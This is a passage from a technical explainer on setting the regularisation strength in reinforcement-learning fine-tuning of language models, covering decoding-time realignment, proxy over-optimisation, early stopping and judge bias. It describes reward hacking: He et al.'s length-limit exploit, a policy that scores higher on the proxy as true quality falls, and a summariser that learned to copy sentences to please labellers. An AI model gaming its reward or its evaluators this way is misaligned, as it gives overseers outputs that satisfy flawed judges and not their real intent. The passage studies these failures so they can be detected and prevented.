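Whether an engineer can safely remove the regularisation penalty depends on what grades the answers. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, removing it made almost no difference when a program graded the answers, but accuracy collapsed when a small language model graded them.

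Even when a program marks the answers, the surrounding training algorithm can allow reward hacking. He et al. tried ignoring answers that ran past the length limit, so that the model would not learn to cut its reasoning short. Accuracy on completed answers rose, but more and more answers hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell, which they describe as a form of reward hacking. The run used the same entropy target of 0.2 as their other experiments, and an entropy target cannot be used to detect this kind of failure.

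### Many strengths from one trained model

Searching for β is expensive because each value needs its own training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to try many values after training only once. Let π_β be the best policy for coefficient β. The one-step formula says that π_β/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising this ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), the factor for a coefficient of β/λ. The best policy at that strength is therefore proportional to

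π_ref(y) × ( π_β(y) / π_ref(y) )^λ.

In the three-answer problem, training at β = 1 multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1.72, 0.63 and 4.68. These factors and the reference probabilities are enough to calculate the exact policy for β = 0.5, without using the rewards. Squaring the factors, multiplying them by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16.

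A language model has too many possible answers for this, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. At each position, both models calculate logits for the next token, and the program samples from the mixture

λ × (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits).

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 approximate a model trained with a weaker penalty. When Liu and colleagues asked a 7B model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but the text started to become incoherent.

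Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Mixing the models' weights instead of their logits avoids this increase but performs worse. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to find promising strengths and retraining only at those. They report that the mixed model behaves very similarly to one retrained at the corresponding β.

The approximation mixes one token at a time, so it ignores how the choice of a token affects the rewards available later, which the exact formula takes into account. The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum for β, but real runs often stop short of it. If training has not produced an exploit, raising λ may not reveal that a longer run with a weaker penalty would produce it. Engineers also still need some way to judge which of the candidates the method produces is best.

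### Why the proxy reward cannot choose β

Comparing candidate values of β by their proxy reward always favours the weakest penalty. For the optimal KL-regularised policy, the derivative of the expected proxy reward with respect to 1/β equals the variance of the proxy reward under that policy. Since variance is never negative, lowering β never reduces the expected proxy reward. Including the penalty in the comparison does not help, because lowering β raises the objective for every policy that differs from the reference, and so raises the highest attainable value.

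Suppose the engineer in the three-answer problem instead uses a second judge, which gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. This judge correctly ranks the right answer A above the confident error C, but it still ranks C above the harmless evasion B.

| β | Proxy reward | Second judge's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
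| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.375 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 1.62 | 0.67 | −0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

Tuning on the proxy selects β = 0.1, the worst setting in the table. The second judge's score peaks at about β = 0.375, which avoids the worst result but still leaves the model worse than before training. Tuning on a judge that is much better than the proxy can therefore still give too weak a penalty if the judge shares part of the proxy's error.

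New prompts do not solve this problem when the same reward model scores the answers. Nor does high accuracy on held-out comparisons. Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between the proxy and true objectives is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution),

where χ² measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a χ² of 99 give a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing. They add that preference labels typically do not reveal the error itself, because people say which answer is better and not what reward each deserves.

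### Stopping on held-out judgements

Engineers can save checkpoints during a run, have people or an independent model judge them, and keep the best one. The 2022 reward-model experiments suggest that early stopping, which needs only one training run, can replace tuning β.

The checkpoints can be widely spaced. If quality follows the reinforcement-learning curve fitted in those experiments, saving a checkpoint each time the KL divergence doubles guarantees that at least one comes within 2 per cent of the largest possible gain, as long as the checkpoints continue past the peak. Identifying that checkpoint is harder, because detecting such small differences takes many judgements.

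Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also favours checkpoints that were lucky in the evaluation. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the reference policy, and people compare each with it 100 times. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will appear to win about 58 per cent of comparisons on average. Collecting new judgements of the chosen checkpoint removes this bias, but not errors that the judges make consistently.

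Ziegler and colleagues encountered such errors with human judges. During training, they regularly asked labellers to compare two answers from the current policy with two from the original model. On the final summaries, labellers preferred the trained model to human-written references 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

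Copying did make the summaries more accurate, so the labellers had some reason to prefer it, but their preference still differed from what the researchers wanted. On questions with four options, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, but with the labellers only 38 per cent of the time on cheerful text and 46 per cent on Reddit summaries. They warned that when the same labellers are used for training and evaluation, the evaluation shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those labellers.

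Ziegler and colleagues added their validation comparisons to the reward model's training data, which saves labels and is reasonable as long as each new policy gets fresh comparisons. But the old comparisons are then no longer independent of the reward model, so anyone who later used them to choose β would be testing the model on its own training data.

### What each method needs and what it can detect

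| Method | What engineers must supply | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's automatic α | An entropy target and a starting α | Entropy above or below the target | Poor task performance and a wrong reward |
| Meta-SAC | A reliable critic | Values of α that lower the estimated return | A wrong reward and inflated soft values |
| Adaptive α for reasoning models | An entropy floor and a step size | Entropy collapse | A wrong reward and exploits that keep entropy high |
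| KL controller or budget | A KL limit and a sound reference policy | Movement away from the reference policy | Exploits that need little KL |
| Search over β, by retraining or realignment | A judge for the candidates | Whatever the judge can recognise | Errors the judge shares with the proxy |
| Early stopping | Repeated judgements during training | A fall in judged quality | Errors the judge shares with the proxy |

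Two other methods, the stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for λ, need an estimate of how unreliable the proxy is. If that estimate came from a judge who shares the proxy's errors, the proxy would look better than it is and engineers would regularise too weakly.
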